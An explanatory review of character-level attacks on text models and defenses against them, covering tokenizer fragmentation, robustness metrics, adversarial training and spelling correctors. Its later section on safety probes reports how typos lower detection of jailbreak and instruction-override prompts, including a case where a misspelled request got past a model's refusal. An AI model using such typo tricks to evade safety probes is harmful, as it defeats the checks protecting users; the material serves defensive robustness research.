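# Defenses for text models against typos and character-level attacks

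## How character edits mislead text models, and how robustness is measured

Typos and character-level attacks are small changes to the letters of a text. People can read past them easily, but they can alter a text model's response. These models include classifiers, which sort film reviews into positive and negative or emails into spam and legitimate mail, and large language models, which answer questions and carry out instructions. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) point out in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that spammers were misspelling words to get past email filters by the mid-2000s, and that internet users under censorship did the same. Accidental typos cause similar problems.

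Researchers have tried to defend models by training them on misspelled text, correcting text before the model processes it, replacing words with codes that typos don't change, building models that process individual characters, or running a model on many altered copies of an input and combining the results. Judging these defenses requires an understanding of why one letter can affect a model so much and a measure of success that remains valid when someone is deliberately looking for failures.

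### Tokens and fragmentation

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of numbers it learned in training, and then computes with the vectors. Tokenizers get their vocabulary from a large sample of text, mostly by frequency. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe in *TokSuite*, common words usually get a token each, and rarer words are split into pieces. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" whole while another cuts it into "dog" and "s", which lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog". Tokens that are whole words or parts of words are called subword tokens.

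The scheme works well until somebody mistypes a common word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give the example of "development", which is a single token. Swap two neighboring letters to get "develpoment", and the tokenizer returns four tokens: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". The model then never uses the vector for "development". Adding an "f" in the middle ("develfopment") gives "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", which include the unrelated word "elf". Splitting a misspelled word into more and rarer tokens is called fragmentation. How badly a typo fragments a word depends on the text used to build the vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer built from web pages full of "teh" may well have a token for "teh".

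A model can sometimes recover a word that a typo has broken into fragments. Kaplan and colleagues examined the layers of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and found that at the best layer it rebuilt the intended word for about 40% of misspelled words, compared with more than 80% of correctly spelled words that they had split into pieces. Still, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that fragmentation remains the leading explanation for the errors that typos cause in newer models.

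### Kinds of edit

A character edit is any insertion, deletion, substitution or swap of characters, whether deliberate or accidental. The literature has no agreed classification of these edits, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) complain in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, but the kinds below cover nearly everything that defenses must handle.

| Edit | What happens | "miserable" becomes |
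|---|---|---|
| Insertion | An extra character appears | misferable |
| Deletion | A character drops out | miserble |
| Substitution | One character replaces another | misezable |
| Swap | Two neighboring characters trade places | misreable |
| Keyboard slip | A neighboring key replaces the right one | miserabke |
| Changed spacing | A space appears inside a word, or vanishes between two | mise rable |
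| Homoglyph | A look-alike with a different Unicode code replaces a letter | miserable, with a Cyrillic "а" |
| Invisible character | A character with no visible shape slips in | miserable, with a zero-width space after the "s" |

The rows overlap, since keyboard slips and homoglyphs are both substitutions with a short list of likely replacements. They have separate rows because they differ in whether a reader can notice them. Readers easily correct "miserabke" but cannot see the edits in the last two rows. The tokenizer works on character codes, not shapes, so it handles those edits like any other unfamiliar string. In tests of one group of models, *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found invisible characters as damaging as visible ones, with losses that closely followed the growth in the number of tokens.

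A misspelling like "misreable" could come from a hurried typist or a spammer. The difference is that a typist's error can fall anywhere, usually on a word that hardly matters, while an attacker can try many edits and keep the one that works. *Adv-BERT* (2020) measures the effect of choosing where the typo goes, using a sentiment classifier built from BERT, a 2018 language model that most of the early research used. With no typos, the classifier was right on 92.9% of film reviews. Accuracy fell to 86.1% after one typo in a random place, and to 69.0% after one typo where the model's gradient was largest. The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to each part of the input. A typo where it was smallest left accuracy at 91.7%.

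Subword tokens give an attacker more distinct inputs to try. A model with a whole-word vocabulary maps most misspellings to the same "unknown word" symbol, so if one typo in a word doesn't cause an error, another typo in that word probably won't either. With subword tokens, different typos tend to produce different token sequences, so each gives the attacker another chance to cause an error. Pruthi and colleagues found that models reading word pieces or characters were more vulnerable than the whole-word model, although they had expected these models to cope better because they can use whatever is left of a misspelled word.

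### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance, the standard measure of how far apart two strings are, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It can be computed recursively. If the two strings begin with the same character, their distance is the distance between the strings left after removing that character from both. If they begin with different characters, their distance is one plus the smallest of the three distances left after removing the first character of both strings (a substitution), of the first string only (a deletion), or of the second only (an insertion). When one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

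The words "Hello" and "Haloo", a pair from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), have an edit distance of two. Turning "Hello" into "Haloo" takes two substitutions, "a" for "e" and "o" for the second "l", while the other letters already match. One edit would not be enough, because an insertion or deletion would change the word's length and a substitution would fix only one of the two mismatches.

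Swapping two adjacent letters, as in "porblem" for "problem", is a single typing mistake but counts as two edits in Levenshtein distance, because the definition has no swap operation. Many papers on typos count a swap as a single edit anyway, so "one edit" in one paper and "distance one" in another can mean different sets of strings.

Edit distance also ignores meaning. "Loved" and "lived" are one substitution apart, and so are a Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. Researchers treat a small distance as a sign that a person would still read the text the same way, which is usually true but occasionally wrong.

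Abad Rocamora and colleagues call a model *k*-robust on a sentence if it gives the same answer for every string within Levenshtein distance *k* of that sentence.

### Clean, attack and robust accuracy

For a whole test set, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, set out the measures that most later work uses under one name or another. Let *f* be the model, *x* a sentence and *y* its correct label. Let *B(x)* be the set of all versions of *x* that the attacker may produce, with *x* itself among them. Write **1**[…] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and *E* for the average over examples. Then:

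- clean accuracy = *E* **1**[*f(x)* = *y*]
- attack accuracy = *E* **1**[*f(a(x))* = *y*], where *a* is one particular attack, a procedure that picks some version *a(x)* from *B(x)*
- robust accuracy = *E* min **1**[*f(x′)* = *y*], with the minimum over every *x′* in *B(x)*

The minimum in the last line makes robust accuracy a demanding measure. If a sentence has a million permitted versions and the model is right on 999,999 of them, the sentence scores zero.

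Attack accuracy is much easier to compute than robust accuracy because it needs only one altered version of each sentence, but it can only overstate robust accuracy. When an attack fails on a sentence, either no harmful version exists or the attack missed it, and the sentence counts as correct either way. In the BERT experiment above, ten typos placed by the gradient-guided attack left accuracy at 53.0%, while ten typos in random places lowered it to 39.3%. Running only the gradient-guided attack would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 13.7 points.

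When the set of permitted edits is small enough, trying all of them gives the exact robust accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted single edit on each film review, and a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is its robust accuracy for one edit under their rules. For two edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, so, as they acknowledge, their two-edit figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

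A certificate approaches from the other side. It is a proof, for a given sentence, that no version in *B(x)* changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. Proof methods usually rely on approximations that err on the side of caution, so a proof may fail on a sentence that is in fact safe. It never succeeds on one that is not. Hence

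certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 sentences. It still gets 60 right under an attack, and a proof shows that no allowed edit can make it fail on 35. Its robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better proof method can only raise the lower one.

### The number of variants

Exhaustive search is rarely possible because the number of variants multiplies with each word in a sentence. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word (an insertion, deletion, substitution or swap, using lowercase letters) as long as the first and last letters stay the same. This gives the sentence "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 variants.

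The count is easy to reproduce. "The" has one inner letter, the "h". The attacker can replace it in 25 ways, delete it, or insert a letter on either side of it. The insertions give 51 different strings, because an extra "h" looks the same on both sides. With the unaltered word, that makes 78 possibilities. In general, a word with *n* inner letters and no doubled letter among them has 52*n* + 26 forms, which gives 182 for "movie", 78 for "was" and 390 for "miserable". The attacker chooses a form for each word independently, so the four words together have 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 variants. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take five days. The film reviews in the standard test set are longer and average about 10<sup>97</sup> variants each.

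An attacker who may make only one edit in the whole sentence has far fewer options. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give an upper bound of (*A* + 1)(2*L* + 1) on the number of strings within Levenshtein distance one, where *A* is the size of the alphabet and *L* is the length of the sentence. With 26 letters and the space, a 23-character sentence has at most 28 × 47 = 1,316 such strings, and any model can check all of them in moments. Robustness to one edit per sentence is therefore a very different claim from robustness to one edit per word, even if both are called robustness to typos.

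### The usual restrictions, and the reading research behind them

The attacker's edits have to be limited in some way. If any edit were allowed, the attacker could turn "miserable" into "wonderful" letter by letter, and a model would be right to change its answer. The limits most papers adopt come from Pruthi and colleagues, whose attacker edits only the inner letters of a word, skips very common words such as "the" and words shorter than four letters, and makes one or two edits per sentence. Jones and colleagues kept the outer letters fixed but dropped most of the other limits, so their attacker can change "the" to "thae".

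The justification comes from the psychology of reading, and in particular from a text that circulated online in September 2003. Written in jumbled spelling, it claimed that the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last stay in place. It credited Cambridge University, which had done no such research. A page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge traces the idea to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham and explains why the sample was so easy to read. Its short words barely changed, its grammatical words stayed intact and kept the sentence structure clear, and most swaps involved neighboring letters. Other sentences jumbled by the same rule are hard to read.

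Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of thirty students reading eighty sentences with swapped letters in about 40% of the words. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Swaps among inner letters slowed them to 227, swaps at the ends of words to 189, and swaps at the beginnings to 163. This order supports the rule about outer letters, though inner swaps also slowed reading.

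The same research gives less support to the other edits attackers use. Rayner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which letters were replaced instead of swapped. Reading time doubled when the replacements looked like the original inner letters ("pncblem" for "problem") and tripled when they did not ("prkylem"). These examples replace two letters each, so they are harsher than a single typo, but they suggest that an inner substitution slows a reader more than an inner swap, and the usual rules treat the two alike. The rules also don't guarantee that the meaning survives, since they allow "salt" to become "slat".

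A stronger objection to the usual constraints on character edits is that real attackers don't have to follow them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants a review misclassified can make one word unrecognizable, as long as a reader still gets the point of the sentence. Adding or removing a space is as easy as swapping two letters, but the usual constraints forbid it.

### The adaptive attacker

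How much the attacker knows about the defense affects the score as much as the rules above on which edits are allowed. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it, while a non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed attack prepared without that knowledge. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests programs that browse the web on a user's behalf against an adaptive attacker who knows the defense's inputs, prompts and decision rules. This attacker can try an attack, see the response and revise it for up to ten rounds, but has no access to the model's weights or gradients. Other studies grant that access too. Both versions let the attacker know the defense because a defense should keep working after people find out how it works.

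When a spelling corrector sits in front of a classifier, a non-adaptive test takes misspellings that fooled the classifier on its own and checks whether the corrector repairs them. It probably repairs most, because nobody chose them with the corrector in mind. An adaptive attacker runs every candidate through the corrector and the classifier together, looking for a typo that the corrector changes into the wrong word. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) built adaptive attacks on 12 defenses for large language models, and none held up.

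A defense can also do well against a capable attacker but fail badly when the permitted edits change slightly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Jones and colleagues' robust encoding, which converts a word and most of its misspellings to the same code before passing them to the model. They began with five restrictions: the attacker could not edit the same word twice, edit a word's first letter, edit its last letter, edit words under four letters, or use characters other than lowercase English letters. Their attack succeeded on 0.96% of the sentences the model had classified correctly. Then they lifted one restriction at a time. Allowing edits to short words made no difference, and allowing repeated edits to a word raised the success rate only to 5.46%. Allowing edits to the last letter raised it to 71.72%, and allowing edits to the first letter raised it to 88.93%. When the attacker could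 use characters other than lowercase letters, the rate reached 98.09%.

The model and its clean accuracy of about 84% stayed the same throughout, so the drop in attack accuracy from roughly 83% to under 2% comes entirely from a change in *B(x)*. The same objection applies to certificates, since a proof about lowercase inner letters doesn't cover sentences with a stray capital or a Cyrillic "а".

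## Training on misspelled text

The most direct defense against typos is to include them in the training data, so that the model learns to handle them. Noise augmentation alters training sentences at random, while adversarial training searches for edits that make the current model fail and trains on those. Random typos take little compute to generate and can prepare a model for accidental typos, but they give little protection against someone who is deliberately looking for a failure.

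### Average typos and worst typos

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let *L* be the loss and, as before, let *f* be the model, *x* a sentence, *y* its label and *B(x)* the set of versions an attacker may produce. Noise augmentation also needs a recipe for making typos, such as "replace one letter in every tenth word with a neighboring key". Let *Q(x)* be the random misspellings of *x* that the recipe produces. The two methods look for weights that minimize different quantities:

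- noise augmentation: *E* *L*(*f(x′)*, *y*), where *x′* is a random draw from *Q(x)*
- adversarial training: *E* max *L*(*f(x′)*, *y*), with the maximum over every *x′* in *B(x)*

Researchers call minimizing the loss on worst-case typos a min-max objective, because the attacker chooses typos that maximize the same loss. This objective corresponds to robust accuracy, while minimizing the loss on random typos corresponds to accuracy on random typos.

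A model can do very well on random typos and badly on worst-case ones. The 23-character sentence in the previous section had up to 1,316 strings within one edit. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of being right on each of them, independently of the others. It would pass almost any test with random typos, but its chance of being right on all 1,316 is 0.999<sup>1316</sup>, or about 27%. In practice a model's mistakes cluster on a few important words, which makes the real chance higher, but average accuracy is still a poor guide to the worst case.

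### Whether one kind of typo prepares a model for another

Much of the early evidence on noise augmentation comes from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translator's. They retrained a model that built a vector for each word from short patterns of letters.

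They made some typos by program, including swaps of two inner letters, scrambles of the whole word and slips to a neighboring key. They took others from lists of errors that people had really made, in Wikipedia articles and in the writing of language learners. Wherever a word appeared on a list, they replaced it with one of its recorded misspellings, which changed about 40% of the French words. For each kind of typo they trained a separate model on text full of it, then tested that model on every kind. These are the BLEU scores for French:

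| Trained on | Clean text | Swaps | Full scrambles | Key slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Key slips | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scrambles, key slips and human errors mixed | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

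Each model did well on the kinds of typos it was trained on, but usually no better than before on other kinds. Training on key slips raised the score on key slips from 8.26 to 38.88 but did not change the score on swaps. Training on full scrambles also helped with swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but it lowered the score on key slips from 8.26 to 3.11. The models' weights may explain these results. After training on scrambles, the weights were nearly equal across letter positions, so the model had largely stopped using letter order. After training on key slips or human errors, the weights varied much more, as expected if the model relied on particular letter patterns.

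Training on synthetic typos, whether of one kind or several mixed, never raised the French score on human errors by more than 1.3 points. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German human errors and found that 34% followed the sound of the word, as in "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter. None of their typo-generating programs produced either kind of error. Training on human errors helped with human errors, but the training and test misspellings came from the same lists, so many of the test errors had also appeared in training. It also lowered the score on clean French by almost 14 points.

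Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result with a different method. They left each word unchanged with 60% probability and otherwise applied a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, each with 10% probability. They drew new typos on every pass through the data, so the model saw the same sentence misspelled in different ways. The test again used misspellings made by people.

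A model trained on clean text dropped from 34.20 BLEU to 12.49 when 39% of the German words contained recorded errors. The model trained on random typos scored 23.34 on the same text, recovering half of the loss. The same training recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point in all three languages, and in French they rose. The benefit was largest on very messy text, and was only 0.22 points when 2.4% of the German words had errors.

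Karpukhin and colleagues then removed one kind of typo at a time from the German recipe. The score fell from 23.34 to 14.96 without deletions and to 18.81 without insertions, while removing swaps hardly changed it. This fits the earlier finding that a third of the German errors were missing letters. It also explains much of the disagreement between the two papers, since Belinkov and Bisk's programs never added or removed a letter. Some of the disagreement may also come from Karpukhin and colleagues' decisions to keep most words clean and vary the typos between passes, which they did not test separately.

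The recipe made almost no difference to translations of Reddit posts. French-to-English scores rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and English-to-French scores fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Misspellings are a small part of what makes such posts unusual. For example, a French writer may deliberately drop five letters to shorten "catholique" to "catho", and training on random one-letter typos doesn't teach a model to recognize such abbreviations.

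### When random typos are enough

Noise augmentation is a reasonable choice when the developer knows roughly what errors to expect and no attacker is choosing them. Scanned documents are a good example, because a scanner tends to keep confusing the same characters. Sperduti and Moreo describe a method by Namysl and colleagues that can turn such knowledge into training data. It places an empty symbol before and after every letter of a word, picks a few positions at random, and replaces what is there according to a table of probabilities. Replacing an empty symbol with a letter produces an insertion, and replacing a letter with an empty symbol produces a deletion. A developer who has measured how often the scanner reads "e" as "c" can put that rate in the table.

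Another variation trains the model to correct typos as well as perform its main task. In a translation method by Passban and colleagues, also covered in Sperduti and Moreo's survey, the training target is the translation followed by the correct spelling of the misspelled source word.

Typing habits change, and any program that generates misspellings produces some of them more often than people do. Sperduti and Moreo add that no training set can cover all possible combinations of characters. A missing combination may hardly matter if real users rarely type it, but an attacker can look for such combinations.

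### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training tries to find them first. Pruthi and colleagues used a simple version:

1. Train the model on clean text.
2. Attack the current model and collect altered sentences that it misclassifies.
3. Add a random selection of them to the training data with their original labels.
4. Train the model further on the enlarged data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until accuracy under attack stops improving on a separate set of sentences.

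The repetition matters because each round of training changes the model. Edits that fooled the previous version may not fool the new one, which may have other weaknesses.

Step 2 is the hard part. In image recognition, where adversarial training has worked best, the attacker can use the model's gradient. Pixel values are numbers, so the attacker can repeatedly compute the gradient and nudge each value in the direction that raises the loss. Text doesn't allow small nudges, because there is nothing halfway between "e" and "a". For a model that reads subword tokens, a character edit can also change the length of the input. When "development" becomes "develpoment", one token turns into four and every later token moves three places along. The gradient estimates the effect of slightly changing the original token's vector, but it has no entries for the three extra vectors.

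For this reason, Jones and colleagues wrote in 2020 that standard gradient-based adversarial training could not be applied to BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later found ways to use gradients for character attacks, but these attacks did worse than trying edits and checking the loss.

Searching for a harmful edit is slow because the model has to be run on each candidate, whereas noise augmentation makes typos without running the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attack, Charmer, first puts a space at each position in the sentence, one at a time, and measures how much the loss rises. It then tries every character at each of the 20 most sensitive positions and chooses the edit with the highest loss. Sentences in their film-review data have 214 positions on average, counting the gaps between letters. Even with an alphabet of only 26 letters and a space, plus the option of deleting, the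 search runs the model 214 + 20 × 28 = 774 times to find one edit in a sentence of average length.

### Results against a deliberate attacker

Pruthi and colleagues compared both kinds of training on the BERT film-review classifier from the previous section. For noise augmentation, they added one randomly misspelled copy of each training review. The table gives accuracy in percent when the attacker chooses the edit.

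| Attacker may make | No defense | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| One swap | 64.1 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| One deletion | 59.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| One insertion | 46.2 | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| One key slip | 54.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| One edit of any of these kinds | 45.8 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| Two edits of any of these kinds | 24.6 | 15.8 | 20.2 |

Noise augmentation helped against three of the four kinds of edit, but not against insertions. When the attacker could choose the kind of edit, the augmented model was 4.8 points less accurate than the undefended model. Adversarial training improved accuracy by 1.2 points. With two edits, both defended models were less accurate than the undefended one. Correcting the text first with a word recognizer gave 75.0% accuracy against one edit.

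Both defended models made few errors on their training data, so they had learned the misspellings they saw. According to Pruthi and colleagues, they failed when the attack altered new words. This is unsurprising given how many misspellings are possible. The 8,544 reviews in the data contain over 16,000 different words, and a six-letter word has more than a hundred one-edit misspellings under the rules of the test, which makes over a million in total. Augmentation adds at most 8,544 altered reviews with one typo each. Learning one misspelling of a word doesn't necessarily help with another, since the two may become quite different tokens.

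Training on more random typos helps somewhat. Jones and colleagues added four misspelled copies of every training sentence and let the attacker edit every word. Over six language tasks, average accuracy under attack rose from 6.6% to 12.2%, while average accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 83.1%. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.7% to 15.4% on a task that asks whether a sentence contradicts, follows from or is unrelated to another, but fell from 10.0% to 1.0% on a paraphrase task. The attack was weak, trying only a handful of misspellings per word, so the models' robust accuracy is probably much lower.

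### Training against a stronger attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues got far more out of adversarial training in 2024. They also trained BERT on film reviews, but with an objective from image research called TRADES:

*E* [ *L*(*f(x)*, *y*) + *β* max *D*(*f(x)*, *f(x′)*) ]

*D* measures how much the model's outputs differ between the original and altered sentences, and the maximum again runs over the versions in *B(x)*. The first term rewards correct answers on clean text, and the second rewards giving the same answer after an edit. The constant *β* sets the balance between them.

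One study compared two attacks for generating the altered sentences used in training: Charmer, limited to a single character edit, and TextGrad, which replaces whole tokens, as in most earlier work on adversarial training for text. The study trained five models with each attack and measured how often new attacks on them succeeded.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character attack | Success of word-replacement attack |
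|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| Against character edits | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| Against token replacements | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training against token replacements raised the success rate of character attacks by 3.32 points. That increase is smaller than the standard deviation across the five models (4.87 points), so it is weak evidence that such training does harm but good evidence that it doesn't help. The training also lowered accuracy on clean text by 11.5 points. Training on character edits, in turn, did nothing against word replacement. As with the translation models, training improved robustness mainly to the kind of change in the training data.

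Training directly against character edits worked well. It raised accuracy under attack from about 33% to 69% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points. The attack figures are clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed, because attack success rates count only sentences that the model classified correctly before the attack.

This is a much larger gain than the 1.2 points in Pruthi and colleagues' test, on the same kind of model and the same kind of review. The experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a different training objective and searched for edits as part of it, while Pruthi and colleagues collected successful attacks in rounds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' attacker could also change first letters, last letters and spaces, so their model trained on a wider range of edits.

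The 69% may overstate the model's robustness because the same attack supplied the training and test edits. Charmer examines only 20 positions per sentence, so a model trained against it might have weaknesses at other positions. The test also allowed only one edit, and the undefended model failed on every sentence when the attacker could make up to ten. Still, accuracy on clean text is higher than the roughly 84% of the robust encoding that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested, and the defense doesn't assume that attackers leave the first and last letters of words unchanged. The researchers consider adversarial training more promising than typo correctors or robust encodings.

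*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies the approach to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. Other systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, also use the part of CLIP that processes captions, called the text encoder. The method, LEAF, trains this encoder to give an attacked text nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean text. The training needs no labels, and several applications can use the same robust encoder. LEAF raised accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. With the LEAF encoder, Stable Diffusion also produced better images from altered prompts.

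Training a model to detect an attack is easier than training it to classify the altered text correctly. Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, attacked two classifiers, labeled the altered posts "abstain", and retrained the classifiers on these and normal posts. The success rate of character attacks fell from 73.1% to 1% on one dataset and from 93.5% to 11.1% on the other. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the model then gives no useful answer on altered text. It may also abstain on posts with accidental typos. They don't report the retrained classifiers' accuracy on unaltered posts, which matters because a model that abstained on every post would also reduce the attack success rate to zero.

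### Retraining safety probes

Sperduti and Moreo found that fewer researchers have proposed new defenses against misspellings since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on them are expensive. Retraining a small classifier attached to the language model costs much less.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained safety probes on misspelled text. A language model computes a vector for every token at each of its layers, and a probe is a small classifier that takes some of these vectors as input. These probes were meant to separate malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and attempts to override the model's instructions, from ordinary ones. Their basic probe used only the last-layer vector at the end of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024. They trained and tested it on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets.

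Each test prompt received up to five edits, mostly near its end: a period in place of the question mark, a typing slip in the last word, another in an earlier word, a misplaced capital, and an added or missing final period. The prompts averaged 3.3 character edits. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without typos and 85.4% of those with typos.

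The position of the edits explains much of the drop. A single typo rotated the vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most affected by typos just before it.

David and colleagues then retrained the probe on prompts with random typos. They used four kinds of edit: a key slip in the last word, an added or missing final period, a misplaced capital, and a changed punctuation mark at the end. Each had a 50% chance of appearing in a prompt, and every prompt got at least one. This was meant to prepare the probe for combinations of typos that nobody could predict exactly. The test combination also included a key slip earlier in the message, which the training edits did not.

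| Probe | Malicious prompts caught, no typos | Malicious prompts caught, with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Retrained on typos | 97.54% | 93.84% |
| Retrained to read after a fixed suffix | 99.26% | 98.65% |

Retraining recovered about 70% of the lost performance without hurting performance on clean prompts. Some of the remaining failures occurred on prompts with a single edit that was in the training data, so unfamiliar combinations of edits do not explain them all. The retrained probe caught 95.68% of malicious prompts when the only edit was a key slip in the last word, and 93.84% when the only edit turned a final period into a slash. It also caught 93.84% with the full set of edits.

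The suffix in the last row worked better because it moved the probe away from the typos, to a point where most of the disturbance had faded. David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message, retrained the probe to read the vector at the end of that text, and discarded the extra text before the model wrote its reply. This method also doesn't require guessing which typos users will make.

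David and colleagues generated typos with a fixed procedure and did not search for the edits that would do the most damage to each prompt, so the 93.84% is closer to an average than to a worst case. The retraining results also don't cover prompts with typos throughout. When every second word had a key slip, the original probe's detection rate for malicious prompts fell by 6.9 points. In one example, the language model began to answer a question about breaking into the Pentagon that it had refused when the spelling was correct.

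New kinds of prompt were a bigger problem than typos. David and colleagues left each of seven datasets out of training in turn and tested the original probe on the one left out. Without added typos, it caught an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts, again while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary prompts.

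## Correcting the text before the model reads it

A front end is a separate component that corrects or normalizes text before the main model reads it. The main model doesn't have to be retrained to tolerate typos, so one front end can serve many models. Training a corrector takes no labeled examples, because a program misspells ordinary text and the corrector learns to restore the original words.

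The main danger is a wrong correction. A misspelling such as "acress" at least looks unusual. If a corrector turns it into "across" when the writer meant "actress", the model receives an ordinary word and no sign that anything is wrong.

### Choosing the likeliest word

The classic method is the noisy-channel model, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, trace to work at Bell Laboratories and IBM around 1990. It treats a typo as the result of sending a correct word through a channel that sometimes changes letters. Let *t* be the typed string and *w* a word the writer may have meant. The corrector looks for the *w* that is most probable given *t*, and Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts that are easier to estimate:

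*P*(*w* | *t*) = *P*(*t* | *w*) × *P*(*w*) / *P*(*t*)

*P*(*t*) is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can ignore it and pick the word with the highest *P*(*t* | *w*) × *P*(*w*). The first factor is the chance that someone who meant *w* would type *t*. The second is the chance of *w* appearing, ideally given the words around it.

Suppose a writer types "acress". The corrector lists the dictionary words within one insertion, deletion, substitution or swap, and scores each one. The table shows four of the seven slips that could explain the typo. The word probabilities come from a 404-million-word collection of English, and the slip probabilities come from counts of real typing errors.

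| Intended word | Slip | *P*(*t* given *w*) | *P*(*w*) | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" typed for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | "t" left out | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra "s" after the "e" | 0.0000321 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 |
| access | "r" typed for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

"Across" scores slightly higher than "actress" as a correction for "acress". Typists drop a "t" after a "c" far more often than they type "e" for "o", but "across" is 13 times as common as "actress", which just outweighs that difference. The correct word is "actress", because the typo came from a description of a "versatile acress whose" talents the writer praised. "Whose" is about 170 times as likely after "actress" as after "across". When *P*(*w*) accounts for the words on both sides, "actress" scores about 2,000 times as high as "across".

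These probabilities describe accidental typos, but an attacker can choose one that people rarely make. If someone wrote "acress" for "access", the corrector would return "across", because "access" scores almost 150 times lower. Context could also help correct this word, unless the attacker misspelled the neighboring words too.

Between 25% and 40% of spelling errors happen to produce another real word, such as "there" for "three". A corrector that checks only words missing from its dictionary overlooks them all. Checking every word catches some of these errors but puts correct text at risk. In the phrase "two of thew", for example, the noisy-channel score for "the" is 35 times as high as the score for "thew", a rare word for muscular strength. Here the correction is almost certainly right, but the same preference for common words leads correctors to replace unusual names. Jurafsky and Martin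 describe more careful systems that change *t* to *w* only if

log *P*(*w* | *t*) − log *P*(*t* | *t*) > *θ*

where *P*(*t* | *t*) is the probability that the writer meant exactly what they typed, and *θ* is a threshold. A higher threshold protects more names and lets more typos through.

### Recognizing words with jumbled letters

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, built a corrector around the finding that people read words fairly easily when only the inner letters are out of order. It works in four steps:

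1. Record the first letter of the word, the number of times each letter occurs in its interior, and the last letter.
2. Join the three records into one vector. The order of the inner letters plays no part in it.
3. Feed the vectors into a recurrent network, which processes the sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the words so far.
4. At each word, compute a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary and output the most probable one.

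The vectors for "beautiful" and two misspellings show what this does to different typos:

| Part of the vector | "beautiful" | "beuatiful" | "beautful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | b | b | b |
| Inner letters | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | a, e, f, t, u, u |
| Last letter | l | l | l |

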